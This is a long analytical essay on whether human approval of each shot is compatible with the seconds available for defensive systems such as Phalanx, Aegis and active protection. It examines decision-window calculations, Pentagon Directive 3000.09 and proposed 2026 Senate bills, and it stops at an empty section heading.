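# Mandatory human review and the speed of defensive lethal force

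## What is the objection to mandatory human review?

Mandatory human review of lethal force requires a person to check a weapon's proposed attack, with the power to refuse it, before the weapon fires. The idea became prominent in 2012, when Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and the US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Governments have since spent years debating such weapons at the United Nations, though the weapons still have no agreed definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Much of the debate concerns machines that hunt for targets, but the objection to mandatory review is strongest when a machine is defending people against an attack already on its way.

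In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. American warships had used missiles to stop dozens of earlier Houthi attacks at longer range, but this one reached the ship's last layer of defence, a radar-guided gun called Phalanx, which destroyed it. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, quotes an estimate by Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, that the missile was then about four seconds from the hull. If a rule had required a sailor to approve the shot, the sailor would have had to notice the alert, judge whether the object was a missile, and answer, all before a burst of fire that itself took two or three seconds by Schuster's estimate.

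### From detection to firing

Phalanx can carry out the whole sequence by itself, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file on the gun, *MK 15* (2021). Its radar searches for and detects an object, and a computer checks it against settings such as speed and altitude, as the military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher explain in *Out of the Loop* (2013). The system tracks the object, fires, and then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. A rule that a person must approve the shot adds a step between tracking and firing. The time available for that step is the decision window, which closes at the last moment when firing can still stop the attack. That moment comes some time before impact, because the gun needs time to fire and because a missile that breaks up very near a ship can still hit it with large fragments.

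Militaries can give a person several roles in this sequence. Under per-engagement approval, often called "human in the loop", a person must approve each shot or target, and the weapon does not fire if nobody answers. Under supervised autonomy, or "human on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches, and it fires unless someone steps in. With pre-authorisation, a commander decides before the attack that the weapon may fire by itself within stated limits of place, time and target type. Under full autonomy, the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody supervising it.

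The last two terms can describe the same weapon, since one refers to what a person decided beforehand and the other to what the machine does afterwards. An essayist on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the example of a land mine. Somebody chose the weight that sets it off and where to bury it, so even a mine operates within limits that people set. The essayist therefore prefers the phrase "human-starts-the-loop" to "human-out-of-the-loop". But if even a mine meets this description, then human-set limits are a weak safeguard in themselves, and the protection depends on how narrow they are.

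People can agree on every fact about a weapon system and still disagree about whether a human is "in the loop", because they define the loop differently. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but only "on the loop" if it covers just speed and distance. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, holds that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where to use it.

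### Three things called review

"Review" is just as ambiguous. It can mean approving a shot, as in the imagined rule aboard the Gravely, or approving a mission's limits. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton describe a commander who authorises a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour in a defined area. The commander sets in advance the target characteristics, the confidence the machine must reach and the procedure for aborting. Warships already work this way. Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes how the commander of a ship with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, selects among programs for different expected threats and does not approve each intercept.

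The third meaning is legal and technical review of a weapon before anyone fields it. Lawyers ask whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, as a biological weapon is. Whether soldiers use it lawfully is a separate question. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, a rifle remains a lawful weapon even when a soldier shoots a prisoner of war with it. Engineers test whether the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions. In the United States, several undersecretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve the development of certain autonomous weapons.

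Of the three kinds of review, only approval of each shot necessarily adds seconds to an engagement. Fielding reviews can take months or years, but they end before an attack begins. Commanders normally approve a mission's limits beforehand too, although this may cause a delay if the situation changes and they have to redraw the limits during the attack. Showing that approval of each shot is too slow therefore doesn't show that the other two reviews are too slow.

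### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Some defensive responses must come within seconds.
2. Human approval uses up those seconds.
3. Adversaries do not accept the same step.
4. The side that reviews its shots therefore loses people or battles that it could have saved.
5. No faster form of review both saves the time and keeps the safeguard.

The first two premises are enough for a serious complaint that doesn't depend on rivalry. The Houthis didn't need an autonomous weapon to leave the Gravely's crew only a few seconds, because the missile would have covered its last mile just as fast however slowly they had decided to launch it. But the premises leave open how many seconds are at stake. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued for autonomy with a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to answer a Chinese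 hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. A person who has 90 seconds to decide is in a very different position from one who has four, so the second premise could hold in one case and fail in the other.

On the second premise, the Cove essayist claims that an operator who simply accepts the machine's recommendation "will inevitably slow the response", and that a person cannot process the information fast enough against several missiles at once, some of them supersonic. The first claim is nearly a truism, since any added step takes time. The objection depends on the second claim, that the added time exceeds the decision window.

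The third premise is that delay matters because adversaries may act faster. Military writers often describe combat as a race between cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as OODA loops. Schmitt and Thurnher warned in 2013 that a weapon tied to a human operator "might prove unacceptably slow", and that a force without fully autonomous weapons would end up "ceding initiative on the battlefield". A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief applies the argument to current AI. According to the essay, machines can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. A review step can then be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage", because adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling".

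The word "may" matters here because the essayist's figures come from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack on it fell below a year in about 2021 and below a day in 2026. The figures show how badly a slow human step can hurt a defender of networks, but they do not measure how long an air-defence crew has or how any adversary controls its missiles. The essayist accepts that the lethal case is harder.

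The proponents disagree among themselves about the fifth premise. They mostly agree that supervised autonomy does not solve the problem. It saves the time that review would take, but the Cove essayist expects the supervisor to be too late to stop a mistake when the tempo is high. Some people who want tighter control of these weapons share that view. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes supervision that turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions.

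The Cove essayist, Carey, Deveraux, and Wesley and Poynton all recommend some version of pre-authorisation as a way to keep human judgement, exercised earlier and with more time to think. Deveraux borrows a standard from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who holds that a weapon's action meets the requirement of human judgement if it follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. If these writers are right, the fifth premise is false, and their argument defeats a rule that a human must approve each engagement, but not human review in the wider sense.

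The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, sees a real loss when a commander approves limits in advance instead of each shot. In its position paper, the ICRC (2026) stresses that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know beforehand which people or objects it will hit, or exactly when or where it will strike. The commander has approved a category of target, and the machine later determines whether a particular object belongs in it. A person approving the shot would have had to make that judgment. How much is lost depends on the setting. In an empty stretch of ocean, almost everything that dives at a ship at missile speed is a missile. Near a busy air corridor, an object that fits the category is much more likely to be something else.

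### What the proponents concede

Hardly any of these writers want to remove people from lethal decisions in general. The Cipher Brief essayist limits the argument to a specific class of decisions and says of the rest, "we want a human making them". The Cove essayist calls human-in-the-loop control "the only acceptable system" for operations such as drone strikes, in which operators have minutes or hours. Wesley and Poynton would put the strictest requirements for direct human review on weapons that select human targets or operate in populated areas, and would ban autonomous nuclear launch. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a general ban, accept that existing law would forbid some conceivable autonomous weapons and severely limit the use of others. They also expected people to set the target criteria and the area of operations, at least for the foreseeable future.

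Schmitt and Thurnher also give reasons for autonomy besides speed, including the number of staff that remotely operated aircraft need and the risk that an enemy will jam the link to the operator. Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has made approval of every engagement "effectively dead", and cites jamming and overloaded operators as well as lack of time. Jamming is a separate argument because a severed link prevents human approval even when there are minutes to spare. Faster review would not necessarily solve that problem.

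Supporters of review also make concessions. Jacqueline Viteznik, in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She grants that this delay would be a disadvantage against a Chinese or Russian system that engages at machine speed. She also exempts time-critical defensive systems, such as those that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, because physics fixes the time available to them. The two camps therefore nearly agree about the Gravely's four seconds, but they disagree more about whether the same reasoning extends to attacks on vehicles, crewed aircraft and people.

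### Why others want the step

The first reason for requiring review is distinction, the rule that attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. Deveraux quotes the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant. A soldier may be wounded, retreating or trying to surrender, and recognising this requires understanding the context. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a weapon that cannot distinguish can still be lawful where there are no civilians, for instance against tanks in a remote desert. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher critical of autonomous weapons, partly agrees, accepting that they could be used ethically in roles where the question of surrender seldom arises.

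The second argument for human review is accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), the campaign's statement to UN negotiators, welcomes draft treaty language under which responsibility cannot pass to machines. A named person who approved a shot can explain the decision to an investigator and be punished for it. Proponents of autonomy answer that the commander who set the limits can do the same. The Cipher Brief essayist would place more of the responsibility on developers, testers and policymakers.

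The ICRC also cites the danger of escalation. A machine that misidentifies an aircraft or a boat can fire on it before anyone has considered whether the incident is worth a war. If the other side's machines respond as quickly, the exchange may grow before either government understands how it began. There is also a moral reason, beyond these practical ones. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they identified as machines autonomously targeting humans.

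An incoming missile is a materiel target, so it cannot surrender, and nobody's dignity suffers when a machine destroys it. But a defence system acts on sensor data, and an object it tracks on radar may turn out to have people in it. Deveraux regards autonomy in missile defence as accepted practice, but says it became accepted despite "numerous high-profile incidents that killed friendly forces and civilians".

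## How much time does a defender have, and how much does a human decision take up?

The Gravely's crew had about four seconds because the missile had already come through the outer defences. A crew that detects the same missile at the horizon has longer to decide, and a short formula gives an estimate of how long:

W = (D − R) / v − T − F

W is the decision window. D is the distance at which the defender first detects the threat, R is the shortest distance at which an interceptor can still usefully hit it, and v is the threat's speed. The first term, (D − R)/v, is the time between detection and the last useful hit. T is the time the sensors need to form a track, and F is the interceptor's flight time. If W is zero or less, there is no time for anyone to review the shot.

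### What sets each term

The curvature of the Earth limits D for a missile that flies just above the sea. By the standard radar-horizon formula, a radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 3 metres from about 25 km away. The Fandom wiki article *Sea skimming* gives 28 to 46 km, while *Integrated Ship Defense*, by Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), uses about 10 nautical miles, or 18.5 km. All three are engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped develop the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System.

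The defender can partly choose R, the distance at which it tries to intercept the missile. Trying at 5 km leaves time to fire a gun if the interceptor misses. Waiting until the missile is 1 km away gives the crew more time to decide but leaves little chance of a second attempt.

T is included because a single radar echo isn't enough to fire on. Bath (2020) explains in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* that a ship's combat system combines successive measurements into a track, which holds everything the system knows about one object, including its position, velocity and type. The system must also establish whether the object is an attacker or something harmless, such as an airliner. A rotating radar can take several seconds to measure the object again, and a supersonic missile travels kilometres in that time. The Ship Self-Defense System shortens the wait by handing the target to a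 fire-control radar, which measures it much more often.

F depends on R because an interceptor takes longer to reach a more distant meeting point. A faster interceptor gives the crew more time to think and a better chance of a hit.

The formula simplifies by treating tracking and deciding as consecutive steps, although a crew with intelligence of a coming attack can start thinking about the decision before the radar detects anything. It also counts waiting only as a loss, but Bath shows that the system becomes more certain of a target's position and identity as the target approaches, so a reviewer who waits may decide on better evidence.

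### Four illustrations

The table applies the formula to four threats. The results are illustrative, because the real values vary with the weapon, the weather and the defender's equipment, and militaries keep many of them secret.

| Threat | First detected at | Speed | Must be hit by | Tracking and interceptor flight | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 100 m | 300 m/s | The vehicle itself | 0.3 s in all | About 0.03 s |
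| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 306 m/s | 5 km | 3 s + 6 s | 56 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 926 m/s | 5 km | 3 s + 6 s | 12.6 s |
| Shahed-type drone | 15 km | 51 m/s | 3 km | 10 s + 30 s | 193 s |

The grenade's whole flight lasts a third of a second. Kempinski and Murphy (2012), in *Technical Challenges of the U.S. Army's Ground Combat Vehicle Program*, a working paper from the Congressional Budget Office, consider a protection system that reacts in 300 milliseconds. It could stop a grenade from the common RPG-7 launcher only if the attacker fired from at least 30 to 100 metres away, depending on the grenade's speed. At 100 metres, the system may need nearly all of the flight time to react. A system that reacted in half a millisecond could stop a grenade fired from within 10 metres, but a person still could not take part, because a faster system does not lengthen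 the grenade's flight.

*Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a training text for the US Navy's fire controlmen, gives the subsonic missile's speed as Mach 0.9 (nine-tenths of the speed of sound). At that speed, the missile would reach the ship in 82 seconds. Tracking, the interceptor's flight and the 5 km margin take up 26 of those seconds, leaving nearly a minute. The training text similarly puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute.

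The supersonic missile's speed, half a nautical mile per second, comes from Prengaman and colleagues, whose own example gives the defender less time than the one in the table. They start from a horizon of 10 nautical miles, which leaves 20 seconds before impact, and estimate that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds. They conclude that "man-in-the-loop" processes "cannot be used in this case". With the table's allowances for tracking and interception, their missile would leave less than six seconds for the decision. The 15-second estimate is for a manual decision with the equipment of about 2001. A person who only has to answer a computer's recommendation might be faster, but would have to be more than twice as fast to decide in time.

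The time available depends on how far away the defenders detect a missile, as well as on its speed. *Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981) describes a Mach 3 missile that a group of warships detects 100 nautical miles away, about three minutes before impact. In that time the group has to track and identify it, decide which ship should engage, pass on the order, fire, check the result and perhaps fire again. Phillips's missile is slightly faster than the supersonic sea-skimmer in Prengaman and colleagues' example, but the defenders have about nine times as long because they detect it ten times as far away.

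The calculation for the Shahed, an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven attack drone, assumes that it flies at 185 km/h and that the defenders launch an interceptor drone about twice as fast. Even with this slow interceptor and a generous ten seconds for tracking, the crew has more than three minutes.

### What a delay costs when there is still time to fire

The decision window ends at the last useful shot, so a crew that uses all of it has given up any earlier shots. Bath gives a formula for what those are worth. If each shot has a probability p of destroying its target, and the defence gets n shots at each of N attackers, the probability of stopping the whole raid is

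P = [1 − (1 − p)^n]^N

If five missiles attack and each defensive shot has an 80% chance of success, firing three shots at each missile gives the defence a 96% chance of stopping all five. The chance falls to 82% with two shots per missile and 33% with one. These figures assume that the shots succeed or fail independently, which is more plausible when the defence uses different kinds of weapon, such as a missile and then a decoy. Prengaman and colleagues estimate that a ship typically needs three engagements per attacker to be reasonably safe.

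Proponents of the objection can therefore argue that review may remove the chance of a second shot, which is a better argument than the claim that a person can never answer in time. Suppose a review takes eight seconds. Against the supersonic missile in the table, a crew that fired without review would learn the result of its first shot at about the last moment when it could fire a second. A crew that reviewed first could fire only once, or would have to fire two interceptors together and perhaps waste one. Against the subsonic missile, the reviewing crew could still fire several times in succession, so the delay would matter much less.

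### Many attackers at once

A saturation attack shortens the time available for each target. If k reviewers each need r seconds per track, they can review at most kW/r tracks within the window W. Two reviewers who need eight seconds per track can review 14 subsonic missiles in 56 seconds, or 48 drones in 193 seconds. They can review only two supersonic missiles in 12 seconds, one fewer than the formula gives, because each reviewer runs out of time during the second track.

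Eight seconds is an assumption, and whether people judge well at that pace is a separate question. The next table shows how the number of tracks changes under other assumptions. Its figures include only completed reviews and are for attackers that all appear at once.

| Arrangement | Subsonic missiles | Supersonic missiles | Shahed-type drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, 8 s per track | 14 | 2 | 48 |
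| Four reviewers, 8 s per track | 28 | 4 | 96 |
| Two reviewers, 15 s per track | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Two reviewers, 8 s per track, detection at twice the distance | 34 | 8 | 120 |
| Two reviewers, 12 s per group of five tracks | 40 | 10 | 160 |

Adding reviewers helps only if a single review can be finished in the time available. If each decision takes 15 seconds, a hundred reviewers could not approve one shot at a supersonic missile in time. Extra reviewers also have to coordinate. Phillips warns that several systems may engage the same target, which wastes ammunition, and reviewers who approve shots independently could cause the same problem.

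Doubling the detection distance for the supersonic missile more than triples the window, from under 13 seconds to nearly 40, because the deductions for tracking and interception stay the same. A ship's own radar cannot detect a sea-skimming missile at 50 km, but an aircraft or another ship may be able to. Bath describes networks through which American ships share radar measurements, and the SM-6 interceptor, which can use such data to hit targets beyond the horizon. Spending on sensors can therefore add time for human review, although a commander could use that time to fire another shot instead.

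Grouping produces the largest numbers in the table, but a reviewer who approves five tracks as a group relies on the computer having grouped them correctly. If one of them is an airliner flying near the missiles, the reviewer is much less likely to notice.

People may not be the bottleneck. A defence also needs launchers and interceptors, and some interceptors need a radar to illuminate the target until they hit it. The version of the Ship Self-Defense System that Prengaman and colleagues describe for aircraft carriers has four such radars for its Sea Sparrow missiles. If targets already have to wait for one of those radars, a reviewer can examine the next track while the system deals with the previous one, so the review adds little or no delay.

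### How existing systems operate

Active protection systems shoot down grenades and missiles just before they hit a vehicle. Their interceptors have to launch without human intervention to act in time, according to Kempinski and Murphy. At a hearing of the 109th U.S. Congress (2005–2006), a speaker compared the technology to a miniature missile defence that has two or three seconds to act instead of 20 to 30 minutes, with no person in the loop once it is armed. Armies have accepted automatic launch on a large scale. The maker of Trophy, an Israeli system, reports contracts for more than 1,000 systems, according to ADBR's *Australia studies active protection systems for its major fighting vehicles*. Trophy protects Israeli tanks and troop carriers and some American Abrams tanks.

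People still control when such a system is on. Feickert (2016) notes in *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* that the blast and fragments from an interceptor can injure anyone standing near the vehicle, so crews may have to switch the system off around civilians or soldiers on foot. Experienced soldiers who helped test Iron Fist, another Israeli system, on the American Bradley vehicle suggested letting the commander put individual zones on standby while troops get in and out, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The human decision here is to authorise the system in advance to fire over a few metres of ground for a few minutes.

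Phalanx, the gun that saved the Gravely, can also complete an engagement alone. According to the U.S. Navy, its current version adds an optical sensor for small boats, helicopters and drones. But a person takes part in engagements with these slower targets. C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets, artillery and mortars, is a land-based derivative of the same gun, according to *CIWS Phalanx Tests*, a page on a naval history website. Although the gun can fire automatically, a crew with friendly aircraft overhead may not let it.

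In semi-automatic mode, the Ship Self-Defense System recommends an engagement to an operator. In automatic mode, it fires when a track meets conditions that the ship's officers have set. In an example given by Prengaman and colleagues, the system may fire missiles or the Phalanx gun automatically at an object of unknown identity if radar shows it moving at 500 knots or more, while decoys are only semi-automatic. Officers can add limits on altitude and on how close the object's path would come to the ship, but the example leaves these blank. These limits matter because 500 knots is not far above an airliner's cruising speed.

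Automating the decision to fire saves less time than human review takes, because the Navy holds automatic fire to a stricter error standard than a recommendation to an operator. If the system may wrongly recommend a shot once in x hours (the value of x is secret), it may wrongly fire Phalanx by itself only once in 10x hours, and a missile only once in 100x. To meet the stricter standard, the computer has to collect more radar measurements before it fires, which takes longer. Officers can choose a quick-reaction setting that relaxes automatic fire to the standard for a recommendation, accepting more false shots in exchange for speed.

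A crew can also change modes during an attack. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, tells a fictional story, based on a Navy planning document, in which an aircraft leaves a crowded civilian air route and launches missiles at three amphibious ships. The officers evaluate the targets, engage them semi-automatically, and then leave the last kills to the automatic mode, using conditions for automatic fire that they had entered earlier that evening.

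Aegis, the larger system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers every step "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The essayist on The Cove calls its autonomous mode Auto-Special and says that crews work hard on the settings beforehand because they may be too slow to step in. The essayist puts Patriot, a land-based air and missile defence system, in the same "human-starts-the-loop" category. Having such a mode doesn't mean that every Patriot engagement needs it, since a distant aircraft can leave far more time than a missile in its final dive.

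The choice of mode therefore depends more on the time available than on any general preference for machines or people. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend the same pattern to designers. Except when almost no time is left, they prefer per-engagement approval, which they call "management by consent", because it keeps the operator involved.

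### Three classes of case

Some attacks happen too fast for a person to approve the defensive shot. The clearest example is a grenade fired at a vehicle from 100 metres, and a missile that only a ship's last-line gun can still stop is nearly as clear. Requiring human approval for these shots would effectively ban the defence. People can only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on and how tightly to limit it.

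Other engagements leave time to review a few targets. Two reviewers might manage two supersonic sea-skimmers, or 14 subsonic ones, before the rest got through. The design of the review matters most in these engagements, because a supersonic missile can be reviewed in eight seconds but not in 15. A fixed rule also fits them worst, since there may be time to approve firing at the first missile in a raid but not at the twentieth.

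A person can review most or all of the targets in the remaining cases, which include a lone subsonic missile, an aircraft detected far away, and dozens of slow drones. Emil Michael's hypersonic missile also belongs here if all of his 90 seconds are available for the decision. Two reviewers could then check 22 such missiles, with each review taking eight seconds. They could check fewer if the 90 seconds run until impact.

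The same weapon can fall into different classes depending on where it is detected and what the defenders use against it. If a Shahed-type drone appears from behind a hill 5 km away, the interceptor drone in the table can't meet it 3 km out, even if nobody reviews the shot. If the defenders instead have a gun that can hit the drone at 1 km, with shells that take two seconds to get there, they have more than a minute to decide whether to fire.

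## Do existing and proposed rules require a person to approve each defensive shot?

The United States does not require a person to approve each defensive shot. The Pentagon's policy contains no such rule, and none of the main bills that senators introduced in 2026 clearly imposes one for urgent defence. But the bills differ in how they treat the fastest weapons, and two of them contain wording that could restrict some defences, perhaps by accident.

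### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense sets its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version still applied in July 2026, when *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) described how Congress monitors its use. The directive requires that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. *The NDAA* cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the directive as requiring a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

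The directive does not require a human in the loop, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* by Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. He says the drafters deliberately left the phrase out. Many people still believe the requirement exists, and senior officials sometimes talk as if it does, partly because "the loop" can mean either a single shot or a whole operation. Horowitz thinks this mistake does harm because it discourages the armed services from developing weapons that the policy allows.

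Horowitz uses Phalanx, the gun that saved the Gravely, to show what the directive means by judgment. An operator normally controls the gun directly, he writes, but can switch it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. He counts two human judgments, the commander's decision to authorise the gun's use to protect the ship and the operator's decision to turn on the automatic mode. Neither person judges whether a particular object on the radar is a missile. The directive doesn't require a crew to wait for approval before firing, though the crew's commander or rules of engagement may.

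The directive does require senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, once before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. Phalanx is exempt even from this review, because the directive excludes weapons that a person supervises and that defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption covers only local defence against materiel targets. According to Horowitz, the department left these weapons out because they have existed for decades and its ordinary reviews are enough to ensure their safety. They must still pass the tests required of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

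For weapons that do need the senior review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need". Congress tightened its oversight of these waivers in the annual defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the department to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing one. The unclassified notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. These steps affect how soon a unit receives a new weapon, but they don't add to the time a crew needs to fire it.

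### Gillibrand's ban and its exceptions

The strictest of the 2026 bills is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced on June 2. It would forbid the department to develop, buy, field or use autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those under human supervision, so it covers Phalanx. The definition applies whether or not a weapon uses modern AI.

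The main exception in Gillibrand's bill repeats the directive's exemption for supervised local defence. A weapon that doesn't qualify needs an additional review under the directive, but under the bill it is illegal unless Congress passes a resolution to allow it. Doubts about the wording that hardly matter in the directive could therefore decide whether a defence is lawful.

One such doubt concerns the active protection systems that shoot down grenades. The bill defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A sailor watching Phalanx may be able to cut off a burst of fire, but the crew of an armoured vehicle can't stop an interceptor that launches a third of a second after the attack begins. They can only switch the system off beforehand, or afterwards to prevent a second launch.

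The defense secretary could argue that the switch is enough, since one mistaken launch does limited damage. A strict reader could reply that nobody supervises an engagement that ends before a person can react, and that the blast can injure a soldier standing beside the vehicle. The bill doesn't settle the question for the weapons whose shots a person is least able to approve.

The problem is clearer for uncrewed vessels. The exception covers platforms "with onboard personnel", so it wouldn't let a robot boat automatically shoot down an anti-ship missile. A separate exception allows autonomous weapons to intercept surface-to-air missiles and doesn't mention supervision, but it wouldn't cover anti-ship missiles. Losing an uncrewed boat kills nobody aboard, which is a reason to be less permissive, though a weaker one if the boat is guarding a ship full of people.

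Even when a weapon fits an exception, the secretary must certify that it has passed a legal review and realistic tests, including tests against likely enemy countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. The department may approve it only for use within set limits on time, place and operating conditions. If it can't complete an engagement within those limits, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

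The requirement to stop is the only condition that could delay a shot. If a raid lasted longer than the approved period, or missiles arrived from outside the approved area, the weapon would have to wait for a person's approval. Commanders could avoid this by setting wider limits, but those would protect civilians and friendly aircraft less well.

Gillibrand's bill also sets two deadlines for informing Congress. The department must normally notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deploys a new category of "high-consequence" military AI, a term that includes autonomous weapons. In extraordinary circumstances, it may give this notice up to 48 hours after deployment. The secretary must also send Congress a certification at least 30 days before fielding a weapon under one of the exceptions, even in an emergency. Troops might therefore wait a month for a new drone interceptor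 finished during a war.

The bill also has no transition period for weapons already in service. Read literally, it would bar the Navy from using Phalanx from the day the bill became law until the secretary certified the gun. The secretary could prepare the certification in advance, and adding a sentence to a later draft would fix the problem.

If the department wanted an autonomous weapon that fits none of the exceptions, it would have to explain to Congress why weapons under closer human control could not do the job. The bill would speed up the vote by giving committees 20 days to act on a resolution and limiting Senate debate to ten hours. An approval would last three years.

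### Schiff's two exemptions

Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on June 8. The bill would set rules for the design of autonomous weapons without banning them, and would write a version of the directive's senior review into law. A designated commander would be accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" and would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The phrase "class of engagements" suggests that one decision by the commander could cover many shots.

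The first of the bill's two exemptions, like the directive, exempts supervised local defence from the senior review. It also covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which Gillibrand's main exception leaves out. But local defence loses the exemption if the area where the weapon may fire includes a densely populated place or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials must then certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings.

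This review takes place before the military fields a weapon, so it wouldn't delay a shot either. It could still cause trouble if the military later needs the weapon in a place the review didn't cover. An army may buy an air-defence gun to protect a remote base and suddenly need it at a port. If nobody has reviewed the gun for use near civilians, the army has to leave the port without it or break the law. The department could avoid this by reviewing every such weapon for the most crowded place where the military might need it.

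The second exemption lifts the review and design rules but keeps the testing requirements. It applies when the time between detection and interception is "insufficient to allow for individual human authorization of each engagement". This is close to the idea of a decision window, and Schiff's bill is the only 2026 proposal known to describe the problem this way.

Critics of mandatory review also have some reason to worry about the wording. If the bill excuses crews from individual authorisation when they lack time for it, a reader may infer that the bill requires it when they have time. No other clause states this requirement, and the reference to a "class of engagements" counts against it. If the inference is right, a crew with nearly a minute to decide on a single subsonic missile would have to approve the shot. The crew could do that, but might have to give up an early shot.

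The second exemption also requires that the operation not foreseeably kill or seriously injure anyone. Automatic fire at a crewed aircraft would fail this condition, and intercepting a missile over a city might too, because falling debris can kill people. Gillibrand's exception is looser on this point because it covers all materiel targets, which she defines to include military aircraft with or without a crew.

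The list of qualifying defences is poorly drafted. Its first entry covers systems that the military uses "exclusively" against incoming munitions, such as rockets and missiles. Phalanx may not qualify, because the Navy also uses the current version against small boats and helicopters. A separate entry covers "unmanned aircraft systems". Taken literally, this exempts armed drones themselves, although Schiff presumably meant defences against drones.

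A test based on time is also hard to apply to rules about design, because engineers have to design the weapon years before anyone knows how many drones will come. In the earlier illustration, two reviewers who needed eight seconds per target could check 48 Shahed-type drones before the decision window closed. They would have time to authorise each engagement in a raid of 40 drones but not in a raid of 60. The bill also doesn't assign anyone to decide that time is too short.

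Under another clause, if an uncrewed platform loses contact with its operators, its weapons must not select and attack targets that an operator hadn't already chosen. An interceptor drone whose link failed could finish its attack on the Shahed its operator had chosen but could not turn to another. The exemption for lack of time might not help, because the crew may have three minutes to decide about the second Shahed but no way to send the interceptor their decision.

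This restriction supports Carey's argument about jamming more than the argument about speed. It has a clear purpose, since operators can't call off a drone they can't reach. It wouldn't affect a gun aboard a crewed ship.

Schiff's bill contains no waiver. Its rules would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the department would then have another 180 days to review the weapons already in use. It would have to immediately stop using any it couldn't certify as compliant. Another section calls for the department to justify keeping non-compliant weapons in the field, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

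### What counts as selecting a target

Both Gillibrand and Schiff are more permissive toward weapons they call semi-autonomous, which attack only what an operator has selected. The operator need not approve each shot, because a single decision may select a "specific target group". Schiff's examples include a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of tanks. A general category does not qualify, so an operator could not select "all tanks of this model" and leave the weapon to find them.

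Even where the bills call for a person to choose the targets, they don't necessarily call for a separate approval of each one. An officer who sees eight missiles approaching together could probably select them as one group. Under Gillibrand's definition, the weapon could then set the order of attack and time its own shots without counting as autonomous. The officer would have made a decision about those particular missiles, unlike a commander who had approved a category of target the day before.

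Gillibrand's exception for semi-autonomous weapons also excludes any weapon with a mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A gun with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes would therefore need the exception for supervised local defence, even if its crew planned to approve every target.

### Kelly, Slotkin and the Senate committee

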